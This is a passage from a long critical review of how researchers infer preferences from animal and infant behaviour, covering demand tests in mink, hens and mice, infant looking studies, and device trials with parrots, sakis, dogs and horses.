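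The best-known demand test in animal welfare concerns mink, which swim and dive for prey in the wild but live on fur farms in wire cages with a nest box. In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) gave each of 16 farm-raised mink an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven compartments. One held a pool 1.5 metres long and 20 centimetres deep. Five others held a hay nest, a raised platform, toys such as tennis balls, a plastic tunnel, and objects that changed daily, such as traffic cones. The seventh was empty, in case the mink simply wanted more room. The mink lived in this set-up throughout, so they could not wait for a chance to swim outside the experiment. The doors carried added weights of 0 to 1.25 kilograms, each for a week; an average female mink weighs about 1 kilogram.

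The pool ranked first on all four of Mason and colleagues' measures. Demand for it was the least elastic, the mink spent the most total effort on it, and the maximum door weight they would push was highest for it. It also had the largest consumer surplus, which is the area under a curve of demand against door weight. But many mink could open even the heaviest door for several compartments, so maximum weight did not separate those compartments well. In a second experiment, another 16 mink faced doors of up to 3 kilograms and also had to push one to get food. The heaviest door they would open averaged 2.06 kilograms for food, 2.00 for the pool and 1.28 for toys.

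After the first experiment, Mason and colleagues locked 14 mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. It rose by about 50% when the mink had no food and by 34% when they had no pool, but did not rise when they lost the hay nest or the empty compartment. The researchers' claim that the response to losing the pool was "indistinguishable" from the response to losing food is too strong. Fourteen animals are too few to show that two effects are equal, and the test statistic in the author manuscript (t = 2.47) would normally indicate a difference. The rise in cortisol is still evidence that losing the pool was stressful, even if losing food was more so.

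The implications for farmed mink are less certain. Vinke (2008) accepts that most mink work hard for a bath, and that taking it away can cause short-term stress in mink that have used one. But some mink never swim, and Vinke thinks swimming water is probably an incentive that creates its own motivation rather than an innate need. If so, a mink that has never encountered a pool might not miss it. The cortisol test cannot settle this, because every mink in it had already had access to the pool. The results do show that seventy generations of captive breeding have not removed the interest in swimming.

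The choice of measure can also change the answer. As the doors got heavier, the mink in the first experiment visited the pool less often but stayed longer, so their total time there hardly changed. A researcher who counted only visits would think they were losing interest. In *Is out of sight out of mind?*, six mink worked for food, a bath, a toy and social contact, with the resource either in view at the door or distant and screened off. Hiding the resources affected most measures of value for some of them. Only the maximum price stayed the same, which is a good reason to prefer it to elasticity.

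Hens' measured preferences can depend heavily on the task. Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, used operant conditioning, in which an animal learns to perform an action for a reward. Their hens gave litter a low priority compared with a bigger cage, roughly the opposite of what Dawkins had found. Matthews, Temple and Foster (1994), in *Quantifying the environmental requirements of layer hens by behavioural demand functions*, found that hens worked as readily for peat litter as for food. One possible reason for such conflicts is that pecking a key comes more naturally to a hen that wants to eat than to one that wants to bathe in dust. In one early experiment, hens learned to peck a key for food but not for litter, though hens in later studies learned to do both. Harris (2006) measured both preference and demand for sand and sawdust in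 the same six hens and found no clear relation between them. The hens' preferences were small, so this is not strong evidence against either method, but a single test of either kind is a weak basis for designing housing.

Older demand tests often required animals to live alone or go to a strange cage, which can affect how hard they work. Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, instead kept 12 mice together and let them pass one at a time, whenever they liked, through a gate into a test cage. In one corner, a drink always required one nose poke. In another, a different drink required one poke on the first day, two on the second, and so on. A mouse that did not make the required pokes for two days in a row got water elsewhere for one poke and stayed with its group.

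When the drink that required fewer pokes was bitter quinine solution, ten of the 12 mice were still making 64 pokes at a time for water after 64 days, and Kahnau and colleagues stopped the run. When water required fewer pokes and almond milk required more, the run lasted 20 days. A comparison run with plain water in both corners lasted nine days. Mice will evidently make a few extra pokes for something they can get with almost no effort in the other corner, so their willingness to make a few pokes is weak evidence of how much they want it.

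### Asking infants

Robert Fantz, an American psychologist, developed the preferential looking method in the late 1950s and early 1960s. He laid babies on their backs beneath a pair of pictures and watched through a peephole to see which picture was reflected over their pupils. Babies looked longer at some patterns than at others, which showed that they could tell the patterns apart. Fantz could conclude this without knowing whether they enjoyed the patterns.

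Babies can also work to hear a sound. Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer (1980) tested ten newborns less than three days old. Newborns suck in bursts, and the length of the pause between bursts determined whether the baby heard its mother or another woman reading a Dr. Seuss story. Some babies had to pause longer to hear their mother, and others had to pause for less time. Eight of the ten changed their pauses in the direction that let them hear their mother more. Other laboratories have since repeated and extended the finding, using recordings of ordinary conversation as well as nursery rhymes.

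But newborns do not work for everything they recognise. In *Mothers say "baby" and their newborns do not choose to listen*, Moon, Zernzach and Kuhl (2015) let 36 newborns suck to hear the single word "baby" from their mother or from a stranger. The babies averaged 28.7 sucks a minute for the mother and 27.0 for the stranger, not a significant difference. Earlier recordings of brain activity had shown that newborns can recognise their mother from that one word, so Moon and colleagues conclude that the babies did not find hearing it in her voice worth the effort. Without the brain recordings, researchers could easily have concluded that the babies couldn't tell the voices apart. Including a control group, 60 babies completed a session and another 29 were excluded, mostly because they got drowsy.

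Looking times are even harder to interpret, because psychologists read the same behaviour in different ways. If a baby looks longer while hearing the melodic speech that adults use with babies, they usually conclude that the baby prefers it. Marcus and colleagues (1999) instead read longer looking as a response to novelty. They played 7-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ti", then new syllables that either kept the pattern ("wo fe fe") or broke it ("wo fe wo"). The babies looked about 40% longer while hearing the ones that broke it, and Marcus and colleagues concluded that the babies had learned the rule, not that they liked hearing it broken.

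A baby may also keep looking because it has not yet worked out what it is seeing. In an influential model, Hunter and Ames predict that babies look longer at something familiar until they have taken it in, then switch to something new. The result could therefore reverse with an older baby or a simpler picture. Kosie (2023) sets out a large study of this model, on the grounds that psychologists still poorly understand what determines which of two things a baby looks at.

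Large replications have given mixed results. ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers, repeats well-known infant experiments in many laboratories at once. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review its first decade in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. Across 67 laboratories, babies preferred speech directed at infants. Zettersten, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication*, found that the large replication and a meta-analysis of other studies agreed on this. The preference was stronger in babies growing up with North American English, the language of the recordings. But a study in 37 laboratories found that babies did not prefer a character who helps another to one who hinders. About 49% of the 567 babies analysed chose the helper.

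The rule-learning result did not replicate either. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested 839 babies aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories and analysed data from 650 of them. On average, the babies looked equally long whether the new syllables kept the pattern or broke it, and 30 of the 31 samples gave no evidence of rule learning. Babies may still be able to learn such rules, because the average difference could be zero if some looked longer at what was familiar and others at what was new. But neither age nor experimental method made a significant difference to the results, which gives that explanation little support.

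Bigger samples also cannot show what one particular baby prefers. McMillan and colleagues report that many infant measures have low reliability, meaning that the same baby may respond differently on another occasion. Someone choosing a sound for a cot monitor can use the average over thousands of babies, but can learn almost nothing from one baby looking longer at one of two products.

### When a choice is a poor guide to welfare

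In *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?* (2021), Dawkins defines welfare as health plus having what one wants, and explains why choice is central to that definition. Many physical signs are ambiguous. Stress hormones rise when animals get food or a sexual partner, and also when they are trying to escape. A cow's eyes cool when farmers confine her to trim her feet, but also when she gets especially tasty food. Researchers therefore need to establish whether an animal wants to be in a situation before they can interpret these signs. The mink's cortisol is better evidence of frustration because the same mink had pushed heavy doors to reach the pool.

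The "healthy" half of the definition is needed because animals often want things that harm them. Dogs eat chocolate, which poisons them, and *Implications of stress for animal welfare and animal-based research* describes animals that overeat and become obese when food is unlimited. Animals may also ignore things that help them. Rubber mats improve pigs' thermal comfort, but one experiment found no evidence that pigs were motivated to reach them. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, points out that it is easy to test whether a zebrafish wants to eat bloodworms and much harder to test whether it wants to feel healthy. Researchers who rely on choice tests will tend to overrate the things that are easy to offer in a tank.

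An animal's preferences also depend on its living conditions. In studies from the 1960s, caged rats worked hard for opioids, but when researchers in the 1970s housed rats in complex surroundings with other rats, the animals avoided the drugs. The caged rats' choice was real, but it is better evidence about the effects of the cage than about what rats need for a good life. Similarly, pigs and horses in poor welfare may show no interest in sugar water, which researchers generally assume animals like. Preferences also vary with the time of day. According to *An effective environmental enrichment framework*, cattle prefer pasture in the evening, when they want to lie down, and the feedlot in the morning, when they want to eat.

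Familiarity is easier to deal with, because researchers can give animals time to get used to the options, as Dawkins's caged hens needed with the outdoor run. The title of a recent paper on fish, *Habituation with apparatus and group testing improves assessment of fish preferences*, makes the same point. Automated tracking also helps. In *Rating enrichment items by female group-housed laboratory mice*, a tracking system recorded how much time each mouse spent in each of two connected cages over long periods, so the result did not depend on one nervous visit. However, long tests cannot remove the effects of a lifetime in a barren cage, and researchers who test an unfamiliar species may not know what a normal upbringing for it would be.

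A more basic limit is that the experimenter chooses the options. Franks argues that this affects even tests of whether animals value choice itself. An animal in a demand test is already learning, exploring and deciding, so the test cannot easily measure how much it would value going from no choice to some. Other experiments suggest that animals may value this highly. Many species will work for food that they could have for free. This behavior, known as contrafreeloading, might also explain why Kahnau's mice worked for water. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* describes an experiment in which capuchin monkeys chose between two icons, and the one they left unchosen shrank until it vanished. The monkeys occasionally picked the icon they liked less, just to keep it from disappearing. A standard preference test would have counted those choices as evidence that they preferred that icon.

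The equipment can also hide a preference. Roth, Hirskyj-Douglas and Perea García (2026), in *Designing research interfaces for non-human minds*, argue that researchers too often make animals adapt to technology made for people, and may then fail to measure what they intended. They recommend starting from the species' own behaviour and cognition, and improving the apparatus over several rounds. This matters in studies where parrots and zoo monkeys choose what to see or hear on a screen, or horses touch symbols to make requests, because researchers could easily mistake difficulty with the device for a lack of interest.

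Better equipment will not help a choice test capture differences that the animal cannot detect. A cat choosing between two automatic feeders can compare their noise and food, but it cannot tell which one will jam while its owner is away.

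## Trials of devices that animals operate at home and in zoos

In most laboratory tests, the experimenter decides when an animal may choose. ACI researchers have also left devices with pets and zoo animals for weeks at a time, so that the animals decide whether and when to use them. These trials are closer to ordinary life, but owners, keepers and other animals can affect the results. The results can also reflect a novelty effect, in which animals explore a device because it is new and lose interest once they know it.

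### Teaching parrots to make video calls

Wild parrots live in flocks, but pet parrots often lack the company of other birds, and meeting in person can spread incurable diseases. Kleinberger, Cunha and colleagues (2023), in *Birds of a Feather Video-Flock Together*, tested whether pet parrots would choose to call one another by video. Parrots can detect flicker at about twice the rate that people can, so most probably see an ordinary display flickering. Many also see ultraviolet light, which screens do not reproduce. A parrot that avoided the tablet might therefore have disliked how the screen looked rather than the company of the other bird.

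The team began with an 11-week pilot with four birds that already used tablets. Caretakers gave each bird seeds for touching a photo of another bird, then started a call to that bird. Once all four had met, the caretakers stopped giving seeds, and the birds had two weeks to request calls on their own. Some requests didn't lead to calls because the caretakers lived in different time zones. The team had also told caretakers to move away from the screen, but some birds then paced, called out or flew after them. The team changed the rule so that caretakers could sit close by and encourage the birds. The birds became calmer, but it was harder to tell whether they wanted the call or their caretaker's company.

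The main study involved 18 other pet parrots and lasted three months. In the first phase, which took two weeks, each bird learned to touch a bell three times and then a photo of another bird three times, getting a treat after each touch. The caretaker then started the call with the sound off and the tablet at a distance. The caretaker turned up the sound and brought the tablet within reach only when the bird looked comfortable. Each bird met every other bird in its group twice.

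Three birds seemed uncomfortable during calls and would not interact, even with extra support, so the researchers released them from the study. The other 15 formed three trios and three pairs for the second phase, which lasted up to ten weeks. Each group arranged eight three-hour sessions, though one completed only seven. During a session, a bird could ring its bell at any time. Its caretaker then showed it the photos, and if it touched one, the call went ahead. The birds received no treats. Each bird could make up to two calls per session, of at most five minutes each.

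The birds could come right up to the screen or retreat at least a metre from it. Caretakers had to end a video call early if a bird walked or flew away, fluttered its wings or made sharp calls.

A bird had to touch the bell and then a photo before a call began. The University of Glasgow's *Video-calling tech could help lonely parrots flock together* (2023) explains that this double confirmation helped to rule out random calls and birds that just liked the bell, and it probably did. But the birds had earned treats for touching the bell and then the photo, so they may have learned the two steps as a single routine. In that case, the second touch adds little evidence that a bird expected a call. The birds in pairs also had only one photo to touch, so they could confirm a call but not choose whom to call.

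### What the 147 calls show

The 15 birds made 147 of the 234 calls that the rules allowed. Every bird made at least three, and two birds made the maximum of 16. Since the treats had stopped, this is good evidence that most of the birds liked something about the routine. It is weaker evidence of how much they liked it, because the limit of two calls hid how often the keenest birds would have called, and calling never became harder, as it would in a demand test. The total also excludes the three birds that had already shown they disliked calls.

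Some groups called far more than others, with one making 26% of its possible calls and another 94%. Birds that received more calls also made more, which the University of Glasgow took as a sign that the study had helped the birds become more social. A simpler explanation is that in a pair, every call one bird receives is one the other made, so the correlation mainly shows that birds in the same group behaved alike. That could be because the birds got on well or because their caretakers were equally keen.

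Ringing the bell also brought the caretaker, who stayed for the call. Kleinberger and colleagues acknowledge that some birds may have enjoyed this special attention, particularly in homes with several birds. They did not test this with a control condition in which the bell brought the caretaker but no call.

Caretakers' attention cannot easily explain everything the birds did. In the first phase, 14 of the 18 birds reacted within two seconds when another bird appeared on the screen, although three of those 14 moved away. Some looked behind the tablet when the other bird left the picture. One parrotlet generally flew off as soon as a call began and came back only if one particular bird was on the other end. Its caretaker was there for every call, so the caretaker's presence cannot explain why the parrotlet responded differently to that bird.

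How often the caller stayed also helps show whether the birds wanted the calls, but the published figures conflict. The table of reasons for calls ending lists 88 calls that ran the full five minutes, 20 that ended because the receiving bird lost interest, 37 that ended because the caller lost interest, and seven that ended for technical reasons. These add up to 152, but the birds made only 147 calls. The percentages in the same table imply that the caller ended 32 calls, which would give the correct total.

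Kleinberger and colleagues also state that callers stayed engaged in 86% of calls. They say they counted all the calls that the caller did not end, but that gives 115 out of 147, or 78%. Even 78% overstates engagement, because it counts a caller as engaged if the other bird left after a minute. The general finding still holds, since callers stayed much more often than they left. The paper also reports that birds that called more often stayed engaged more often, but this result is less reliable. The paper defines its engagement score in two opposite ways, so a high score could mean that the caller usually stayed or usually left.

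All the caretakers who answered the final questions thought their bird's experience had been positive. The percentages fit 14 respondents, of whom ten called it very positive and four moderately positive. But when Jennifer Cunha, a parrot behaviour specialist and co-author, checked the videos, she found eight calls in which the caretaker had missed signs of disengagement and should have ended the call sooner.

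Eight is a small share of 147 calls, but caretakers could only miss these signs in the 52 or 57 calls (the figures conflict) where a bird lost interest. If all eight were in the second phase, caretakers missed about one in seven. These caretakers had experience training animals, and the research team coached them and answered messages around the clock. Owners who bought a similar device in a shop would probably miss more. Kleinberger and colleagues warn that enthusiastic caretakers tend to overlook discomfort.

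Caretakers also described lasting benefits. One bird began to forage after its caretaker had tried for a year to teach it, and another started flying more. Both birds could have learned from watching their partners, but the study had no comparison group and gave the birds more human attention than usual.

The University of Glasgow quoted Cunha as saying that all the participants would want to continue, but in the paper only 64% intended to. Some may have wanted to continue without intending to, because each call required two caretakers to be free at the same time. According to Popular Science's *What happened when scientists taught parrots to video chat?*, a cockatoo called Ellie and an African grey called Cookie continued after the study and were still calling each other nearly a year later, so novelty probably doesn't explain their calls.

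### Live birds and recordings

Kleinberger and colleagues considered testing whether parrots would respond the same way to a recording. They decided against it, partly because they were uneasy about deceiving a bird that might believe the recording was live. Three of the four authors later took part in a study that made the comparison. In the University of Glasgow's *Polly wants a chatter* (2024), nine parrots each had 12 three-hour sessions over six months. In six sessions they could call live parrots, and in the other six the same procedure played recordings of birds they had met. The nine parrots could again make up to two calls per session.

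| Measure | Live calls | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Calls started, out of 108 possible | 65 | 40 |
| Average time engaged | 266 seconds | 166 seconds |
| Total time reported | 561 minutes | 142 minutes |
| Caretakers who thought their bird responded positively | 77% | 70% |

The reported total times do not match the averages. At an average of 266 seconds, 65 live calls come to about 288 minutes, roughly half the reported total. Counting each live call twice, once for each bird, would nearly explain the difference. But 40 recordings at 166 seconds come to 111 minutes, not the reported 142, and double counting cannot explain that because only one bird is involved in each. The number of calls started is a safer measure than total time.

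This comparison partly tests whether the birds were ringing for human attention. The bell brought the same caretaker and the same tablet in both conditions, so a parrot that wanted only its caretaker's company had no reason to call less in the recorded condition. The parrots started 38% fewer calls when the other bird was a recording, which suggests that many of them wanted a response from the bird on the screen. One caretaker said their parrot liked vocalising with a live bird but quickly lost interest when a recording did not answer.

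Another possible explanation is that the parrots were getting bored with the tablet, since the live calls filled the first three months and the recordings the last three (Glasgow Standard, 2024). The earlier study provides some evidence against boredom. It reported no general decline in calls across its eight sessions, with one group calling slightly less over time and another calling more. However, that study was shorter, and the follow-up could have avoided the problem by giving half of the birds the recordings first. Ilyena Hirskyj-Douglas, who led the follow-up, described it as small and drew no definite conclusion about whether the parrots knew the difference between live and recorded calls.

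The caretakers' ratings hardly differed between live and recorded sessions, even though the parrots' behaviour did. The caretakers presumably also knew which sessions were live. From the ratings alone, the researchers would have had little reason to think that the recordings were a poor substitute.

### Monkeys in a tunnel

White-faced sakis are shy South American monkeys that live in trees. Hirskyj-Douglas and Kankaanpää (2021), in *Exploring How White-Faced Sakis Control Digital Visual Enrichment Systems*, placed a see-through tunnel about 3.5 metres up in the enclosure of seven sakis at Korkeasaari Zoo in Finland. When a saki entered, sensors started a silent video on a small screen, which went dark when the saki left. The sakis received no training or food rewards for using it.

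The screen stayed off for the first week to give the researchers a baseline. That week, the sakis spent an average of 168 seconds a day each in the tunnel. The researchers then showed five videos for a week each.

| Week | Video | Visits by all sakis | Average number of sakis present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 67 | 7 |
| 2 | Forest | 89 | 7 |
| 3 | Underwater scene | 235 | 4 |
| 4 | Worms | 119 | 3 |
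| 5 | Abstract images | 61 | 2 |
| 6 | Animals | 15 | 3 |

Daily use per saki rose to 1,002 seconds with the underwater video and 1,131 with the worm video, then fell to ten seconds with the video of other animals. These differences may reflect the order of the videos rather than what the sakis liked, because use rose and then fell over the six weeks, the popular videos came in the middle, and the video of other animals came last. Hirskyj-Douglas and Kankaanpää accept that they cannot separate the effect of the videos from the effects of novelty and habituation, the gradual loss of response to something familiar.

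The size of the group changed too, because keepers moved some sakis elsewhere. The researchers divided the time by the number of sakis present, but this cannot correct for sakis behaving differently when they have fewer companions or less competition for the tunnel.

It is also unclear how much the sakis watched the screen. They looked at it in 21% of visits when it was blank and in 17% when it was showing a video. Some sat facing the other way, and one slept in the tunnel for more than nine hours. The researchers excluded that visit because it was too dark to check the recording. Scratching, which can be a sign of stress in primates, fell significantly when videos were playing. This may have been a real benefit, but no other behaviour the researchers compared changed significantly, and the group was shrinking at the same time.

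In *Do Monkeys Want Audio or Visual Stimuli?*, Hirskyj-Douglas and Kankaanpää (2022) gave three sakis at the same zoo a tunnel with three zones that each played a different sound or video. They improved the design by alternating three days of sound with three days of video for 18 days, and by also recording the sakis for a week before and a week after with nothing playing. Together, the three sakis used the tunnel for an average of 27.3 seconds a day in the week before, 19.5 seconds a day during the 18 days, and 6.3 seconds a day in the week after.

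None of these differences was statistically significant, and with only three sakis the study could have missed a real effect. Still, without the baseline, the researchers could have mistakenly reported that the sakis chose to play sounds or videos several times a day. The sakis had gone into the tunnel at least as often when it did nothing.

In 71% of visits, a saki walked or ran from one end of the device to the other. The sakis activated the two end zones 62 and 82 times but the middle zone only 13 times, because each sound or video lasted at least three seconds and the saki had usually left before another could start. The sakis do not seem to have learned that different zones played different things, so their use of the zones cannot show which sound or video they preferred.

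The sakis spent more time in the tunnel on sound days than on video days (23.9 seconds against 15.0), but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.18). The University of Glasgow's headline, *‘Monkey media player’ suggests zoo animals may prefer to listen*, therefore goes further than the results. Hirskyj-Douglas and Kankaanpää also point out that a saki can hear sound anywhere in the tunnel but has to turn towards the screen to see a video.

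Use fell from 560 seconds a day per saki in the first study, while videos were available, to about six seconds in the second. Hirskyj-Douglas and Kankaanpää infer that sakis prefer a device that just turns on and off to one with several options. That is possible, but the studies also differed in group size and in what the tunnel played. The zoo's sakis had also encountered similar tunnels in earlier experiments, so the second study's tunnel may never have seemed very new to them.

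### The dog that called by accident

*Forming the Dog Internet* (Hirskyj-Douglas, Piitulainen and Lucero, 2021) describes DogPhone, a ball with a sensor inside that starts a video call to the dog's owner whenever the ball moves. The team developed it through several versions over several weeks and tested it with one dog and one person. WSVN's *Hello from your best friend* reports that the dog was Hirskyj-Douglas's own ten-year-old Labrador, Zach.

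Moving a ball is easy for a dog and needs little training, but dogs also move balls for many reasons other than making a call. Harper's Magazine (2022) published extracts from the record of the calls, and several of the calls look accidental. In one, Zach was searching his bed for something and was "not interested in our call". In another, he knocked the ball while dreaming. Once he rang and then looked confused.

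These entries are useful because the person who took the call wrote down what the dog was doing. A device that only counted calls would have recorded the dream as a request for company. That person was still guessing what Zach wanted, though, and a dog that looks interested when its owner's voice comes out of a computer may not know that moving the ball caused it. The study shows that such a device can work mechanically, but one dog is too few to establish whether dogs in general want to call their owners.

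Requiring a second action to confirm each call, such as having Zach move the ball and then touch a panel across the room, would have prevented at least some of the accidental calls. But a second step can also hide a real wish to call, because a dog that never works it out looks like one that has lost interest.

### What a better trial would need

None of these trials has all the features that would make an animal's use of a device good evidence of what it wants. Each feature prevents a different mistake and has its own drawback.

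| Feature | Mistake it helps prevent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Free access over long periods | Taking obedience to a person for interest in the device | People may have to be available throughout |
| A request that takes some effort | Counting an animal that was just passing | Some animals may give up on things they want |
| A second, different confirmation | Counting accidents | Training can turn both steps into one habit |
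| An exit | Taking an animal that cannot leave for an interested one | It may depend on a person noticing |
| A control condition | Crediting the content with visits that would have happened anyway | An inactive device may teach the animal to ignore it |
| Months of use, with conditions in varied order | Taking curiosity for lasting interest | Few homes or zoos can keep it up |

The parrot studies give stronger evidence that the animals meant to make a request, since ringing a bell and then touching a photo is hard to do by accident. The saki studies have better baselines and gave the animals a better way to stop, because the saki could end the video by walking out of the tunnel, while the parrots depended on a person to notice that they had had enough. A system that automatically ended the call when a bird moved away from the screen would have caught some of the disengagement that caretakers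 missed, but it would not have detected a bird that stayed on its perch and looked away.

Animals explore a new object most when they first encounter it, and in the second saki study the sakis did that exploring during a control week, when the tunnel did nothing. Hirskyj-Douglas and Kankaanpää suspect that this made it harder for the sakis to discover later that the tunnel had started to respond. Researchers could let animals learn how a device works first, then switch it off and on again several times. If use fell each time the device stopped working and recovered each time it restarted, novelty would be an unlikely explanation for that use.

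A better parrot trial could offer three pictures after the bell, one for a live call, one for a recording and one for a few minutes with the caretaker alone. The pictures would change places between sessions so that a habit of choosing one side would not be mistaken for a preference. This would test the attention explanation and reduce the worry about deception, since a parrot could learn which picture led to a bird that never answered. Someone who did not know which option the bird had picked should watch the video with the sound off and the screen hidden, and judge when the bird lost interest. The reported results would still include birds that withdrew.

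The field continues to produce new devices. Robophilosophy's *ACI 2026 Proceedings* lists animal-centred research methods and interactive technologies for domestic and wild animals among the topics of the December 2026 conference, but it does not mention a trial that combines these six features.

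## Taught signals and tests of who is speaking

A parrot that rings a bell and touches a photo may want a video call, or it may just want its owner's company. Researchers who teach an animal a signal need a way to check that the signal expresses what the animal wants, rather than a habit or the expectations of a person nearby. The same problem arises when a helper or a computer produces words for a person who cannot speak.

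### Horses that ask for a blanket

Many owners in Norway and Sweden put blankets on their horses, although horses cope well with cold. A blanket keeps out wind and rain, but it can also rub the skin, restrict movement and cover the places where horses groom one another. In *Horses can learn to use symbols to communicate their preferences*, Mejdell, Buvik and colleagues (2016) taught 23 horses to show whether they wanted a blanket by touching a board with the muzzle. A horizontal line meant "blanket on", a vertical line meant "blanket off", and a blank board meant "no change".

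Training took 10 to 15 minutes a day and followed steps that Nadeau (2022) describes in *Equine Management*. The trainers first gave the horse slices of carrot for walking up to a board and touching it, until it did so without hesitation eight times in a row. Then they showed it one symbol at a time, always one that applied. A horse wearing a blanket saw "blanket off", and when it touched the board, the trainer gave it some carrot and immediately took the blanket off. Next, they showed both symbols together and rewarded the horse only for touching the one that would change something.

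The trainers also made sure that the horse had felt the difference a blanket made. They put a thick blanket on it until it was hot, and checked that it touched "blanket off". On another day, they kept it outside without a blanket in rain or cold until it stood tensely with its tail tucked in, and checked that it touched "blanket on". Once the horse had chosen correctly 12 times in a row, they introduced the blank board. In the final choices, the horse got a treat whichever board it touched, so the treats no longer gave it a reason to prefer either answer. The horses reached this stage after 11 days on average, and all 23 learned the task within the 14 days allowed.

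The researchers then checked the horses' answers against the weather. Horse Illustrated's *Horses Learn to Communicate Blanket Preferences with Symbols* gives results for 22 horses, as one had died. On warm, sunny days, all 22 chose to go without a blanket. In wind and cold rain, 20 of the 22 chose to wear one, and the other two asked for one on days with sleet.

The researchers could test this signal against the weather because they could measure the weather without relying on the horse, the horse could feel it, and it should change what a horse wants. A horse that just liked the vertical line would have touched it as often in sunshine as in sleet. One young horse, Blue, asked for a change every time, apparently because he enjoyed making people work. His choices did not depend on his comfort, so the trainers gave him extra practice in heat and cold.

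In a larger study that included the same horses, *The effect of weather conditions on the preference in horses*, Mejdell, Jørgensen and colleagues (2019) turned each horse out for two hours before it chose, so that it had time to notice the weather. Ten horses started with a blanket on and 18 without, and five were in both groups.

| Conditions | Kept the blanket on | Asked for a blanket |
|---|---|---|
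| Below −10°C | 80% of tests | 90% of tests |
| Above 20°C | 0% | 0% |
| No rain or snow | 59% | 43% |
| Rain | 100% | 85% |
| Snow or sleet | 59% | 75% |
| All tests | 66% of 124 | 59% of 231 |

Sunshine also affected the horses' choices. On a cloudy, windless day at −1°C, all four horses tested kept their blankets on, but on a sunny, windless day at −5°C, four of six asked to have theirs taken off.

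The horses tended to stay as they were. In calm, cloudy, dry weather, horses without a blanket were equally likely to ask for a change or for no change at about −2°C, and horses already wearing one at about 6°C. Between those temperatures, a typical horse would have kept whatever its owner had chosen. Mejdell and colleagues think horses probably ask for a change only when they are uncomfortably hot or cold. "No change" is therefore weaker evidence of what a horse likes than a request for a change.

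Janne Winther Christensen, who studies horse behaviour at Aarhus University, told Science Norway she was surprised that horses chose blankets at all, because blankets often cause sores (*Horses can communicate through symbols*). A horse that chooses a blanket because it feels rain cannot foresee a sore, so its owner still has to check its skin. The horse also has no symbol to ask for a different blanket. According to Horse & Hound's *Not sure what rug to put on?*, high school students in Sweden and riding instructors in Norway are learning the method, and the researchers are writing a handbook.

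### Clever Hans

The horses' handlers could also feel the weather. A handler who thought a horse must be freezing might have accidentally glanced at "blanket on", and horses are good at reading people.

The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Berlin in 1904 for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed to count, read a clock and identify composers. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if Hans could not see the questioner. As the McGill Office for Science and Society explains in *The Dogs That Speak*, Hans was watching for small changes in people's faces and posture when he reached the right number. Hans's owner was unknowingly giving the answers away.

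Mejdell and colleagues argued that rewarding the horse for either choice avoided this problem. That removes one reason for the horse to look for hints, but a horse that has spent days earning carrots from a person may still follow that person's cues. The results in snow are somewhat reassuring, because horses gave up their blankets in 41% of those tests, when many people would expect them to want one. A stricter check would use a handler who could not see which symbol was on which board. *Animal Welfare, Agency, and Animal–Computer Interaction* suggests that touchscreens may also help, because a person does not have to present the options.

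### Dogs with buttons

Thousands of pet owners have bought sets of buttons that play a recorded word when a dog steps on them. To teach "outside", for example, owners usually press the button and then open the door. If the dog presses the button, even by accident, they open the door again. Many sets also include words such as "later" and "love you". In videos on social media, dogs appear to combine words into sentences.

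Federico Rossano's laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, began by testing whether dogs understand the buttons when a person presses them. In *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?*, Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024) visited 30 dogs at home and designed the test to avoid the Clever Hans problem. One researcher covered the buttons with coloured stickers and hid in another room. A second researcher, whose headphones let them hear only music and instructions, pressed the colour they were told to without knowing the word, then stood still for a minute. The owner sat nearby in a sleep mask and headphones. People who did not know which word had played scored the dog's behaviour from video with the humans blacked out. Another 29 dogs did a version of the test in which their owners took part and knew the word.

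After "play", the odds that a dog's behaviour was directed at its toys were about seven times the average across the three words. The result for "outside" and the door was similar. "Food" had no clear effect, possibly because the dogs had already eaten or did not expect a meal at that hour. This is good evidence that the dogs had learned what two of the buttons predict, but it does not show that dogs press those buttons to ask for something.

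It is also unclear what the dogs recognise. In the tests run by owners, dogs reacted similarly to the button and to the owner's voice, so Bastos and colleagues concluded that the dogs attended to the recorded word. Higaki, Faragó and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this in *Sound quality impacts dogs' ability to recognize and respond to playback words*. They recorded commands that 17 dogs already obeyed almost perfectly, and played them through a loudspeaker and through FluentPet, a popular brand of button. The dogs did worse with the loudspeaker and much worse with the button, which cut out much of the sound. Even seven dogs that were exceptionally good at learning the names of toys did about 70% worse with the button than with a live voice.

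These dogs were hearing familiar words from a button for the first time, so the experiment does not rule out that dogs can learn to use one. A dog could learn that pressing the button by the sofa gets the door opened, or learn the button's muffled sound as a new signal. But a dog that understands a spoken word may not recognise it when the button plays it.

In the second San Diego study, *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations*, Bastos, Houghton and colleagues (2024) analysed 194,901 uses of the buttons by 152 dogs over 21 months. About 29% involved more than one button. For each dog, the researchers drew a network linking the buttons it had pressed together and compared this with 1,000 random networks of the same size. Most of the dogs' networks were less random, though some were close to random. Across all the dogs, certain pairs,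 such as "food" and "play", came up more often than expected from how often each button was pressed. The dogs' presses had little connection with their owners'.

Accidental steps are unlikely to explain pairs that recur across many homes, because each board had its own layout. So the dogs were probably telling some buttons apart, but a dog could do that without knowing what the words mean. If pressing "food" and "play" reliably made its owner laugh and come over, the dog might press them again for the attention.

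The data also came from owners, who logged the presses by hand in an app. Bastos and colleagues accept that owners may have been more likely to record presses they found interesting, but doubt that this could explain a pattern across all the dogs, since owners interpret presses differently. This is too optimistic, because owners largely agree about which pairs of words make sense. If many of them left out presses that seemed like nonsense, the same sensible pairs would stand out across homes.

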